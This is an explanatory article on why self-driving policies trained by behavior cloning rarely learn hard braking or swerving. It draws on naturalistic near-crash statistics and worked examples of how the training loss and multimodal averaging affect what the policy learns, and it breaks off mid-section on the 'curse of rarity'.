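# Why driving policies cloned from human drivers rarely learn evasive maneuvers

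## What does it mean to learn driving by copying people?

Behavior cloning builds a self-driving system from recorded human driving. Engineers record a car's sensor readings over many hours on the road, together with the driver's action at each moment, and train a neural network to predict the action from the readings. The network's predictions then control the car. Such a system can follow lanes and turn at junctions without anyone having written rules for these tasks. It rarely learns to brake hard or swerve suddenly to avoid a crash, because human drivers do this so seldom that the recordings contain few examples, and weaknesses in the training method add to the problem.

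### Policy, expert, demonstration

A *policy* is the function that turns what the car observes into an *action*. In a modern system it is a large neural network. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) lists a policy's usual inputs as images from several cameras and an estimate of the car's own motion, such as its position, steering angle and speed. The action may be a control signal, a single point to drive toward, or a path some way into the future, which a simpler controller then follows.

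The *state* is the actual situation on the road, including where every car and pedestrian is, how fast each one is moving, and what color the lights are. A policy receives only an *observation*, which is what its sensors pick up. Writers in the field often use "state" for both. This is mostly harmless, but the difference can matter when a driver brakes for something that no camera recorded.

The *expert* is whoever or whatever supplies the actions that count as correct. In recordings from ordinary cars, the expert is an ordinary driver, and a late or clumsy reaction goes into the training data as the right answer. The expert can also be a program. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), it was a program that drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using information about the scene that the policy never received.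 A *demonstration* is a recorded stretch of expert driving, and a collection of demonstrations makes up the *logs*.

### The training objective

To train a policy, engineers cut the logs into pairs. Each pair joins one observation *o* to the action *a* that the expert took there. Given N such pairs, behavior cloning searches for the policy parameters θ (the network's adjustable numbers) that make the following average as small as possible:

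L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

Here π(oᵢ; θ) is the policy's prediction for the i-th observation, aᵢ is the recorded action, and ℓ is the *loss*, a number that grows with the mismatch between the two. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a network to label photographs, except that the label is the driver's action.

Researchers use different losses. If the driver steered 2 degrees left and the policy predicts 5 degrees left, the absolute difference gives a loss of 3 and the squared difference gives a loss of 9. Codevilla and colleagues chose the absolute difference because it corresponds better to how well a policy drives. A policy can also output probabilities over many possible actions, and the loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. That loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of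 one in a hundred.

The formula has no term for collisions, so a 3-degree error adds the same amount to the average on an empty motorway as it does beside a cyclist. It also leaves out the consequences of an action, because it treats each pair separately from whatever came before or after.

The choice of inputs matters a good deal. At a junction, a driver may turn left in one demonstration and right in another with the same view ahead, so Codevilla and colleagues also gave their policy a navigation command, such as "take the next right". They included the car's current speed as well, because a single image does not show it and the policy cannot learn when to brake without it.

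Cloning is practical because it can draw on large fleets of human-driven cars, needs little manual labeling, and happens offline, where it endangers nobody. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, trains a policy by trial and error, with a numerical reward for outcomes instead of an example to copy. It typically takes millions of attempts or a faithful simulator, and someone has to write a reward that captures good driving. Cloned policies also drive reasonably well in general. In simulated tests that Codevilla and colleagues ran in 2019, their cloned policy did better than the reinforcement learning system and the more traditional designs they compared it with.

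### Open-loop and closed-loop

A system that learns driving by copying people is like a learner in the passenger seat who calls out what she would do while an instructor drives. She is scored on how often her calls match what the instructor does. If she wrongly says "a bit left," the instructor still keeps the car in its lane, so a second later she again sees a well-centered road. When she takes the wheel, the same mistake moves the car left, and she has to make her next decision from too close to the center line.

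*Open-loop* training or testing compares a policy's predictions with a fixed recording, so the predictions don't affect what the policy sees next. In *closed-loop* training or testing, the policy's actions change what it sees next. Behavior cloning trains open-loop, but a car on the road always runs closed-loop.

Suppose the recorded driver brakes for a child. A policy that predicts "carry on" at the first image does not hit the child, because its prediction does not control the recorded car. The next image comes from a car that has already slowed, which gives the policy a second and easier chance. On the street, the policy's mistake would leave the car at its original speed when the next image arrived.

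In *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey published by NVIDIA, Karkus, Igl and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch the method's fundamental gap, because training treats samples as independent in time, but in driving they are not. They still describe behavior cloning as the dominant approach to training driving policies. The independence assumption also causes trouble during training, because standard algorithms assume that examples are unrelated, while snapshots from one drive are closely related. Codevilla and colleagues found that policies trained on the same logs could differ considerably in quality, depending on the network's random starting values and the order of the samples.

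### Where the method came from

*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023), like most accounts, credits the first behavior cloning for driving to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The project later copied human drivers, but its first version did not. In *ALVINN*, the 1989 paper that introduced the system, Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. The correct answer for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 meters ahead. The van then drove itself along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

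Pomerleau had hoped to train the network on real images while a person drove, and he describes doing so in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). A person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to reproduce the person's current steering direction from the current camera image. Afterwards, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

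Pomerleau also saw two things that could go wrong. A driver who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back to it. And a long straight stretch gives the network so many similar images that it loses what it had learned about curves and always steers straight ahead. His main solution to both problems was to shift the camera images sideways in software, so that the van seemed to be off-center, and to adjust the target steering direction to match.

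ALVINN output only a steering direction and could not brake. Returning to the middle of the road was a concern from the start, but the 1989 paper lists stopping for obstacles, or planning a path around them, among future extensions.

Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, credit Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, with proposing and naming "behavioural cloning" as a way to capture skills that human operators could not put into words. Much of the early work concerned flying rather than driving. In an experiment described in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator, producing about 90,000 recorded events. A learning program turned each pilot's records into if-then rules, which then controlled the plane.

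The experimenters paired each action with the situation some time before it, because people take at least a second to respond to a sudden stimulus. They conceded that nobody could know what the stimulus had really been. An error of a second in the pairing hardly matters during steady cruising, but it may span most of a swerve.

The rules also flew very smoothly, without the pilots' spurious actions. Bain and Sammut attribute this to the program pruning away the pilots' inconsistencies, including the corrections they made after lapses of attention. The smoothness is welcome in level flight, but a clone needs to have learned such corrections to recover from its own errors. Bain and Sammut report that a clone "can fail entirely" in situations outside its training experience.

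### Evasive maneuvers and recoveries

An *evasive maneuver* is hard braking, a swerve or both, made to avoid an imminent collision. The hazard often comes from someone else, such as a pedestrian who steps out or a driver ahead who stops suddenly. WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features* reproduces wording from United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which define a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 meters per second squared can no longer prevent the crash. That threshold is about half the acceleration of gravity. The rules call the system's attempt to avoid or soften the collision an "emergency manoeuvre".

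A *recovery* is steering or braking that brings the car back to normal driving after it has deviated on its own. For example, a car that has drifted half a meter toward the curb, with nobody in the way, recovers by steering back.

Recovery and evasion can occur in the same event. A car that drifts over the center line into the path of a truck must then evade it, and a car that has just swerved around a child must then return to its lane. The distinction is still useful because the correct action has a different source in each case. For a recovery, the logs nearly contain it. The human driver was in the middle of the lane at that spot, so the correct action is roughly whatever leads back there, which is why Pomerleau could compute the correct steering for his shifted images. Shifting an image doesn't put a child on the road, and if engineers add one artificially, the recording still doesn't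 show the correct action, because the driver never faced that child and nobody knows what he would have done.

The same limit applies to more recent techniques. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues describe a method that lets a policy drive in simulation, then trains it on actions that lead back toward the expert's recorded path. If the recorded trip was uneventful, the policy learns the useful skill of returning to that path, but it doesn't learn to evade a hazard.

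Tests can separate the two kinds of failure to some degree. In NoCrash, a benchmark built by Codevilla and colleagues, a policy drives the same routes in an empty town, in moderate traffic and in dense traffic, and any collision above a set force counts as a failure. In the empty town, only the policy's own driving can cause a crash. In traffic, other cars and pedestrians also create hazards, and pedestrians may cross at random moments without warning. None of the methods they tested in 2019 handled dense traffic reliably, but dense traffic requires many skills besides emergency braking, so missing evasive maneuvers alone can't explain the result.

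Cloned policies rarely learn evasive maneuvers for three reasons. First, the recordings contain few examples. Codevilla and colleagues observe that most real driving consists of a few simple behaviors plus a long tail of reactions to rare events, so an average over all recorded moments mostly reflects the simple behaviors. Second, the policy's own small errors carry the car away from the recorded paths and into states the expert never entered. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives is called *covariate shift*. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists both problems among the structural limits of learning from demonstrations, and adds that demonstrations are costly and sometimes poor. Third, recordings contain signals that accompany the expert's action without causing it. A policy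 that relies on one of these signals, a failure called *causal confusion*, can match the logs closely and still miss the reason to brake.

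## How often does recorded human driving contain an evasive maneuver?

The best evidence comes from *naturalistic driving studies*, in which researchers fit cameras and sensors to volunteers' own cars and record their everyday driving. The recordings look much like the logs that engineers use for cloning, and trained analysts have searched those from the largest study for emergencies. Police records are of little help because drivers don't report crashes they avoided.

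### The SHRP 2 study

That study was part of the second US Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2). According to the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, more than 3,500 volunteers aged 16 to 98 took part at sites in six states, most of them for one to two years. Cameras filmed the road ahead and behind, and the driver's face and hands. Other instruments recorded speed, braking, lane position and the distance to traffic ahead.

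*Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) defines a *near-crash* as any circumstance that requires a rapid evasive maneuver to avoid a crash, whether by the recorded car or by another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal. The car must not touch anything or leave the road, and the maneuver must be unplanned and quick given the time left before impact. An aggressive lane change made on purpose does not count unless the driver then has to swerve back to avoid a car he had not seen.

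Near-crashes include events in which only the other party evaded and exclude crashes in which the driver braked or swerved too late, so they don't correspond exactly to recorded evasive maneuvers.

There were more than a million hours of video, too much for people to watch, so the analysts used simple rules, called triggers, to flag moments when a car moved violently. One trigger flagged braking at 0.65 g or more, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity, and another flagged sideways acceleration of at least 0.75 g that lasted a fifth of a second. People then watched the flagged moments, starting with the most violent. The braking trigger worked best, but only 22% of the moments it flagged turned out to be a crash, a near-crash or a milder conflict. Drivers could also press a button when something happened, and 15% of those presses marked a real event.

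By 2016 this search had found 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Hankey and colleagues warned that many more near-crashes remained undetected, because they had concentrated on crashes and because violent motion of the car is a less reliable sign of severity for near-crashes than for crashes.

### Near-crashes per million miles

*Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) gives near-crash rates for four age groups. Teenagers (16 to 19) had 185.2 near-crashes per million miles, young adults (20 to 24) had 156.8, adults (35 to 54) had 103.2, and drivers aged 70 or older had 73.0. The adult rate is about one near-crash every 9,700 miles.

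These rates count only at-fault events, in which the recorded driver made an obvious error such as an illegal maneuver or looking away from the road. Seacrist and colleagues excluded near-crashes that someone else caused and minor ones involving small animals, curbs or traffic cones, which left 2,916 of the original 4,818.

That filter suits a study of risky drivers, but a cloned policy also has to cope with other people's errors. Counting all 4,818 near-crashes over the four groups' combined 22.3 million miles gives about 216 per million miles, or one every 4,600 miles.

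The same group had earlier calculated much lower rates of 81.6 for teenagers, 56.6 for young adults and 37.3 for experienced adults. The 2020 rates are more than twice as high because a data release in August 2017 added more than 3,000 events among young and adult drivers. The lower rates came from an unfinished search, so the 2020 rates should replace them.

Published totals for SHRP 2 differ for similar reasons. *Crashing Left vs. Right* uses 2,272 near-crashes and 1,465 crashes, which looks like an early count. The Transportation Research Board also gives the 2016 total of 2,705 near-crashes, but it lists 1,541 crashes instead of 1,549, apparently because eight rollovers do not appear on the project's public website. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* (Dingus, Antin and colleagues, 2019) gives more than 6,900 near-crashes and 1,900 crashes.

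The mileage totals differ mainly because some exclude drivers who hadn't agreed to take part. The instrumented cars covered 49,657,037 miles, according to the National Academies' *Naturalistic Driving Study* (2014), but only about 81% of the trips had a participant at the wheel. If all trips were equally long, participants would have driven about 40 million miles. The Transportation Research Board gives about 35 million, and Dingus and colleagues give more than 32 million. Excluding the other drivers doesn't explain the whole gap, but choosing 32 or 35 million miles changes a per-mile rate by less than a tenth.

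Pairing a mileage with an event count from the same period matters much more. Dividing the 2,705 near-crashes by 35 million miles gives 77 per million, while dividing the later count of 6,900 by 32 million gives about 216. The second result matches the figure for the four age groups, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same recordings.

The older 100-Car study found a higher rate, even though it defined near-crashes more strictly. Its drivers had 760 near-crashes in about 2 million miles around northern Virginia and Washington, DC, or about 380 per million miles, according to *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios*. To count as a near-crash, an event had to include a maneuver close to the limits of what the vehicle could do, according to *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010). Heavier traffic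 or a more thorough search may explain the higher rate.

Other researchers use much lower thresholds. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists one method that counts an event when the car slows at 1.5 m/s² or more and accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² or more. SHRP 2's braking trigger requires about 6.4 m/s². Slowing down while turning a corner can meet both of the lower thresholds, so a near-crash rate means little unless readers know how near-crashes were defined and searched for.

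Near-crashes also differ in seriousness. Analysts rated 2,000 of the SHRP 2 events by severity for the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), which concluded that near-crashes of high or moderate severity can stand in for crashes.

### A worked example

The self-driving company Waymo trained its ChauffeurNet policy on about 60 days of continuous human driving, with artificial perturbations added. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, that is 60 × 24 × 25 = 36,000 miles. The table shows how many near-crashes that distance would contain on average.

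| Basis for the estimate | Near-crashes per million miles | Expected in 36,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers of 70 or more, at fault | 73.0 | 2.6 |
| Adults of 35 to 54, at fault | 103.2 | 3.7 |
| Young adults of 20 to 24, at fault | 156.8 | 5.6 |
| Teenagers of 16 to 19, at fault | 185.2 | 6.7 |
| All four groups, anyone at fault | 216 | 7.8 |
| 100-Car study, anyone at fault | 380 | 13.7 |

The superseded rates would have given one to three. The better estimate for ordinary drivers is about eight, and even the highest is only about fourteen.

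Ordinary drivers are a questionable comparison. The trained drivers employed by self-driving companies probably cause fewer near-crashes than teenagers or distracted commuters. City driving makes near-crashes more frequent, because each mile has more junctions, pedestrians and parked cars than a mile of rural highway. The speed is also a guess, and at 15 miles per hour the same 60 days would cover only 21,600 miles. None of these adjustments is likely to turn eight events into hundreds.

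Near-crashes make up an even smaller share of the recorded time. Sixty days contain about 5.2 million seconds, and eight near-crashes lasting five seconds each would fill 40 of them, or one in 130,000.

The eight events also would not cover the range of emergencies a car can face. In the adult group, 72.5 of the 103.2 at-fault near-crashes per million miles were rear-end conflicts, in which the driver was about to hit the vehicle in front. Only 5.1 involved a pedestrian or cyclist. At that rate, 36,000 miles contain 0.18 such events on average, so the chance of finding at least one is about one in six. An at-fault head-on near-crash happened about once in 2 million miles. Counting events that other people caused would raise these numbers, but a developer would still need far more driving to collect a useful variety.

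The maneuvers also vary little. Seacrist and colleagues found that drivers braked without steering in 73% of near-crashes and both braked and steered in 23%. The remaining 4% includes steering alone, unusual responses, and no response. A log with eight near-crashes would probably contain about six cases of braking alone, two of braking with steering, and none of steering alone.

### How developers search their fleets

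Large companies can collect more driving than this, but they then have to find the emergencies in it. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for a public dataset of rare and difficult scenes. Waymo's software had already labeled its driving logs with the positions and paths of other road users, a map, and predictions of what each user would do next.

The researchers wrote rules that used these labels to find scenes such as pedestrians hidden by an obstruction or bad weather, cyclists losing control nearby, cars cutting in aggressively, debris on the road, and detours around construction. They used Gemini, Google's large language model, to search the database for some unusual objects. People then reviewed what the automatic search had found and kept about 30% of it.

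Xu and colleagues applied the procedure to 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human review reduced that to roughly 0.03% of the original total, about 2,000 miles.

This figure is not the frequency of emergencies, because a rare scene does not always require a rare maneuver. In one scene in the dataset, human raters gave the highest score to carefully following a slow construction vehicle. In another, the best response was to ease to the right past a bus. Turns at junctions make up about 30% of the driving in the dataset, lane changes 10.3%, and joining from on-ramps 1.7%. Most of the rest is moving straight ahead, a category that combines ordinary lane-following with hard braking and swerving, so the published breakdown doesn't show how many segments contain an evasive maneuver.

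Waymo's segments last 20 seconds, and a car at 25 miles per hour covers about 0.14 miles in that time. If each near-crash in SHRP 2 takes up one such segment, the 216 near-crashes per million miles fill about 30 miles, or 0.003% of the driving. On that rough estimate, Waymo's difficult scenes make up about ten times as large a share of driving as near-crashes do. The ratio could easily be off by a factor of two or three, because the drivers, roads and definitions all differ.

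An ordinary scene can also require a rare maneuver. A dry road in daylight with one car ahead would match none of Waymo's rules for unusual surroundings, but if that car stops suddenly, the result can be a rear-end conflict, the most common type of near-crash in SHRP 2.

The SHRP 2 analysts searched by the car's motion, while Waymo's rules mostly select scenes by the car's surroundings, and the two methods miss different things. A search for hard braking misses hazards that the driver avoided by slowing early or never noticed. A search for unusual surroundings finds those hazards, but also returns many scenes in which the right action was to keep driving. A developer who wants evasive maneuvers in particular needs both kinds of search.

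Either way, people have to check the results, which is expensive. In SHRP 2, analysts reviewed parts of about 370,000 of the 5.5 million trip files (6.7%). *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* describes a program that uses how quickly the car was turning to discard moments unlikely to contain a crash or near-crash before anyone watches them. This saves labor, but the program also discarded 8% of the crashes and 19% of the near-crashes.

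### How well people act in an emergency

Behavior cloning treats the driver's action as the correct answer, so the quality of human emergency responses matters as much as their number. Many drivers do nothing in an emergency. In the 100-Car study, Guo and colleagues found that drivers did not react in 23 of 68 crashes, and in 9 of 14 crashes where the conflict was with a vehicle ahead.

Two other datasets show a similar share of crashes with no evasive maneuver. *Near Crash Characteristics Among Risky Drivers Using the SHPR2 Naturalistic Driving Study*, a set of slides by Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, reports evasive maneuvers in 68% of crashes, which leaves about a third without one. *Human error in motorcycle crashes* (2021) reports no evasive action in 35% of 576 motorcycle crashes. Some of this inaction is less alarming than it sounds, because naturalistic studies count trivial contacts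 as crashes. In SHRP 2, 637 of the crashes were low-risk tire strikes, such as clipping a curb in a tight turn.

Drivers reacted much more often in near-crashes than in crashes, with a reaction in 95% of near-crashes in the 100-Car study and 99% in SHRP 2. This is partly a matter of definition, since an event without an evasive maneuver can hardly count as a near-crash. Seacrist and colleagues note that their search relied on the recorded car's motion, so it would have missed most cases in which that car's driver did nothing.

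It is fairer to compare only drivers who reacted. Among rear-end events with a maneuver, drivers who crashed began braking at an average of 2.2 seconds from impact, and drivers who escaped began at 3.1 seconds. These times assume that both vehicles kept their speed. The crash average comes from only 23 cases, but the difference supports the researchers' view that timing separates crashes from near-crashes.

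Drivers often have even less time at junctions. According to *Evaluation of intersection crashes using naturalistic driving data*, the median crash happened 1.35 to 1.44 seconds after the event that set it off, depending on the type of conflict. If a driver needs one second to respond, less than half a second remains for braking.

*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) cites consistent evidence that the time drivers take to brake depends on how the situation develops, and that they brake harder when it is more urgent. In rear-end near-crashes, SHRP 2 drivers reached average peaks of 0.69 to 0.76 g, depending on age group, which is harder than drivers brake in normal traffic. These averages must partly reflect the trigger that looked for braking above 0.65 g, because gentler evasive maneuvers were less likely to enter the data. In crashes where the car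 left the road, evasive braking averaged only 0.41 g, according to *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes*.

Drivers do not always seem to choose well between braking and steering. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) summarizes a 1994 review of test-track, simulator and accident studies, which concluded that drivers prefer to brake and are reluctant to steer, although steering, with or without braking, more often avoids the obstacle. Drivers steered more at higher speeds and shorter distances. That evidence is old, and a car that swerves around an obstacle may hit someone in the next lane. In road-departure crashes, however, steering was the most common response, presumably because drivers were trying to get back onto the road.

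Among the motorcyclists who attempted an evasive maneuver, 81.6% chose the correct one. Among those who chose correctly, researchers found faulty execution in 43% of the braking cases and 38% of the swerving cases. These percentages probably overstate the problem for car drivers, because a motorcycle is harder to control under heavy braking than a car.

### What a policy learns by copying these drivers

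From a recorded evasive maneuver, a cloned policy first learns the driver's reaction delay. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver takes one second to start braking. At ten images per second, the logs contain ten image-action pairs in which the pedestrian is plainly visible and the driver carries on as before. A policy that reproduces these pairs perfectly will also wait a second before braking, although a computer doesn't need that long to react.

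In a junction conflict with 1.35 seconds to impact, such a policy would brake for about 0.35 seconds. At 0.7 g, that would slow the car by a little over 5 miles per hour. Engineers could move the driver's action earlier in the recording, much as Bain and Sammut paired their pilots' actions with earlier situations, but they would have to guess when a response first became necessary.

The policy also learns human drivers' preference for braking. Even a large collection of near-crashes will mostly teach it to brake in its lane, including in some situations where only a swerve would have avoided the collision. Braking in lane is a reasonable default when it is unclear whether the next lane is free. But swerves are the maneuver with the fewest examples in the logs, and the motorcycle evidence suggests that people often perform them badly.

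A third difficulty is that drivers often behave unsafely in the seconds before an emergency. *Applying the Crash Trifecta Approach to SHRP 2 Data* reports unsafe driving behavior in 52% of near-crashes and 70% of crashes. When a driver follows too closely and then brakes hard, the close following usually lasts much longer than the braking, so a policy trained on the whole recording sees more of the behavior that led to the emergency than of the evasive maneuver.

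A policy cannot observe everything that determines a driver's response. *Steer or Brake* (Sarkar et al., 2021) used data from naturalistic crashes and near-crashes to predict whether a driver would brake or steer. Useful predictors included how long and how far the driver had last looked away, when the driver noticed the threat, and whether the adjacent lane offered a way out. A policy can see the adjacent lane, but its cameras normally face the road, so it cannot see where the driver was looking. If one driver brakes late because he was looking at his phone and another brakes early in almost the same scene, the policy is trained to treat both actions as correct.

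Engineers can filter some of this out before training, but each filter also removes useful examples. Removing crashes excludes the drivers who carried on until impact, but also the scenes that proved hardest. Removing at-fault events, as a developer who wants good examples might, would have taken out more than half of the near-crashes that Seacrist and colleagues started with. Discarding every instance of hard braking to keep only smooth driving is worse, because it deletes the emergencies along with the bad habits. In SHRP 2, only about one in five of the moments flagged for hard braking involved a real conflict, and a person had to watch the video to identify them.

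Some of the recorded driving may also not be human. Waymo's dataset of difficult scenes mixes manual and autonomous driving, so a policy trained to reproduce every recorded path would partly copy an earlier autonomous system. That system may react faster than a person, but training would treat its mistakes as correct too.

Filtering can only select from events that were recorded. Xu and colleagues argue that NAVSIM, a driving benchmark built by filtering an existing collection of drives, may therefore not capture the full variety of rare events. Recording more miles reduces the problem slowly. At the adult at-fault rate for pedestrians and cyclists, a developer would need about 200 million miles of driving to collect 1,000 examples.

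## What does training do with the few emergencies in the data?

The training objective averages the loss over every recorded frame. An emergency's share of that loss therefore depends on how many frames it fills and how far the policy's predictions are from the driver's actions in those frames, not on how much harm a wrong action would cause.

### How much the emergencies count

A hypothetical driving log has 10 million frames, recorded at 10 frames per second, and 100 of them come from emergencies. For each frame, the policy predicts where the car will be a moment later. Its predictions are off by 10 centimeters in ordinary frames but by 3 meters in emergencies, because the driver brakes or swerves and the policy predicts that the car will carry on as before.

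If the loss is squared error, the ordinary frames contribute about 10 million × 0.1² = 100,000 over the whole log, and the emergencies contribute 100 × 3² = 900. The policy gets every emergency wrong, yet they account for less than 1% of the loss. The table compares two ways of improving this policy.

| Improvement | Drop in total squared error | Drop in total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error falls from 10 cm to 9 cm | 19,000 | 100,000 |
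| Emergency error falls from 3 m to zero | 900 | 300 |

Under squared error, reducing the error in ordinary driving by one centimeter lowers the loss about 21 times as much as learning every emergency perfectly. Under absolute error, the ratio is more than 300 because large errors don't get the extra weight that squaring gives them.

The 100 frames also contain less information than their number suggests. At 10 frames per second, they cover 10 seconds, or about two five-second emergencies. Neighboring frames look almost the same, so the policy has only about two distinct examples to learn from.

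Few of the network's adjustments during training use these examples, because each adjustment is computed from a small random batch of frames rather than the whole log. Codevilla and colleagues used batches of 120. At that size, about one batch in 830 would include a frame from an emergency, and the other adjustments would depend only on ordinary driving.

Checks during training rarely cover emergencies either. Engineers usually decide when to stop training by measuring the error on recordings they held out, and Codevilla and colleagues held out two hours of simulated driving for this. Two hours of ordinary human driving at 25 miles per hour cover 50 miles. At the rate of 216 near-crashes per million miles, the chance that those 50 miles include even one is about 1%.

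### Averaging over different maneuvers

A log with plenty of emergencies can still teach the wrong action if drivers responded to similar situations in different ways. Suppose a box falls off a truck, and half of the recorded drivers swerve 2 meters to the left while the other half swerve 2 meters to the right. If x is the sideways position that the policy predicts, its average squared error is

½(x + 2)² + ½(x − 2)² = x² + 4

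The squared error is smallest at x = 0, so the best prediction is to drive straight into the box. Going straight has a loss of 4, and either swerve has a loss of 8. If 60% of the drivers had gone left, the best prediction would be 40 centimeters to the left, which still hits the box.

The same thing happens with braking. Suppose that at a given moment half of the drivers are braking at 0.7 g and the other half have not yet reacted. The policy that minimizes squared error brakes at 0.35 g, which no driver did. From 25 miles per hour, braking at half the rate doubles the stopping distance from about 9 meters to about 18.

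Navigation commands resolve this ambiguity at junctions. The NVIDIA study *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu et al., 2025) also supplied them for lane changes, because its policy outputs a single path. But a navigation system cannot indicate which way to swerve around a box that has just fallen onto the road.

With absolute error, the best prediction is the median of the drivers' actions instead of the mean. If the drivers split evenly between left and right, every position between the two swerves has an average error of 2 meters, so going straight has the same error as swerving. If a small majority, say 60%, went left, the best prediction is the full 2-meter swerve to the left. But if 40% went left, 20% stayed in the lane and 40% went right, the median is again straight ahead.

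A *mixture output* avoids the compromise by giving several candidate paths, each with a probability. The policy learns to give each swerve a probability of one half when its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the human driver's path. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design that Waymo uses. The design divides the future into short time steps and, at each one, assigns a probability to every small movement in a fixed list, much as a language model assigns probabilities to the next word. Each step depends on the ones before it, so once a path has started left, continuing left becomes the likely choice.

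A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and removes the randomness in small steps until a plausible path remains. Depending on the random start, the path may pass to the left of the box or to the right, but few paths end up in between. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, cite Diffusion Planner as a recent example that can represent several maneuvers.

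These outputs keep the maneuvers separate, but training still averages the loss over all frames, so emergencies get no extra weight. The car also has to commit to one path. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that proposes several scored paths and drives the one with the highest score. This lets the car choose between left and right, but it can suppress a rare response altogether because the car always takes the most likely path.

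Suppose the logs contain 100 similar scenes with a pedestrian near the curb. In 95 of them the driver carried on, and in 5 the driver braked. A policy that always picks the most likely action never brakes in these scenes, although a careful driver might slow down in all 100 because a collision would be so much worse than a short delay. A policy that samples actions in proportion to their probabilities is no better, because it would brake in 5% of such scenes without regard to which pedestrians step out.

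A separate check on the candidate paths can make the choice between them depend on harm. PLUTO, the planner that Sonmez and colleagues built on, simulates each proposed path and combines the network's confidence with rules about comfort, traffic law and time to collision. Such a check can reject the path that hits the box, but it can choose an evasive maneuver only if the network has proposed one, and the network learned what to propose from the logs.

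### Would unlimited data solve the problem?

A sufficiently flexible network could learn both ordinary driving and emergencies, but the 21-to-1 comparison seems to depend on the policy having to choose between them. Suppose L(s) is the policy's average loss in situation s, and p(s) is the share of the data from that situation. The total loss is the sum of p(s) · L(s) over all situations. If the policy can set its action in each situation separately, it can reduce the loss in one without raising it in the others, so the total is smallest when every L(s) is as small as possible. As long as no share is zero, the shares affect the size of the total but not which policy minimizes it.

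Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) formalize this argument in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They point out that behavior cloning is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the expert's behavior as the data grow, if the policy observes everything relevant and the data cover every situation. When the policy can also represent the expert exactly, they call the problem easy and advise collecting as much data as possible. Simple cloning did very well in their tests on the benchmarks that researchers commonly used to show its failures, so they concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to capture the problems seen in real driving.

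The argument is correct, but emergencies in real logs meet none of its conditions. Most clearly, there is too little data. A large network can fit 100 emergency frames exactly by memorizing what those two streets looked like. This removes the frames' contribution to the training loss but doesn't teach the policy what to do when another child steps out somewhere else.

The training data also covers emergencies poorly. The program that served as the expert for Codevilla and colleagues stopped when a pedestrian was less than 5 meters away and never changed lanes or overtook, so no amount of its driving would include a swerve around a pedestrian. Human drivers do swerve, but a log of careful driving has few scenes in which a car is moving too fast and is too close to brake in time.

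Spencer and colleagues think partial coverage may often be enough. They describe a middle case in which the policy cannot match the expert exactly but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, and they speculate that this case is fairly common in practice. Their analysis limits the ratio between how often the policy meets a situation and how often the expert did, but that ratio may be very large for the rarest emergencies. They agree that training needs further help from the expert for situations the expert never visited.

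The network also needs enough capacity. Codevilla and colleagues trained an older, eight-layer network on their new data, which included pedestrians, traffic and red lights. It could not represent the more complex actions and mainly fitted the stretches where the expert was stopped at traffic lights. As in the invented example, a small network reduces its loss most by learning what fills the most frames. A 34-layer network did better, but a 50-layer network did worse than the 34-layer one.

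The condition that the policy observes everything relevant fails whenever a driver reacts to something outside the cameras' view or reacts late after glancing at a phone. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that an unobserved cause of the human driver's actions can lead to poor driving by the policy even with infinite data.

If some drivers swerve left around a box in the road and others swerve right, a policy that outputs a single path and is trained with squared error learns the average of their paths, which can lead straight into the box. More data of this kind only brings the policy closer to that average.

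### The curse of rarity

Rare events may be hard to learn from even when a log contains enough of them. Liu and Feng (2022) claim this in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, which traces many of the difficulties of self-driving cars to the rarity of dangerous events. Their argument concerns the *gradient*, the set of small parameter changes that would improve the objective fastest, which training estimates by averaging the contributions of the frames in a batch.

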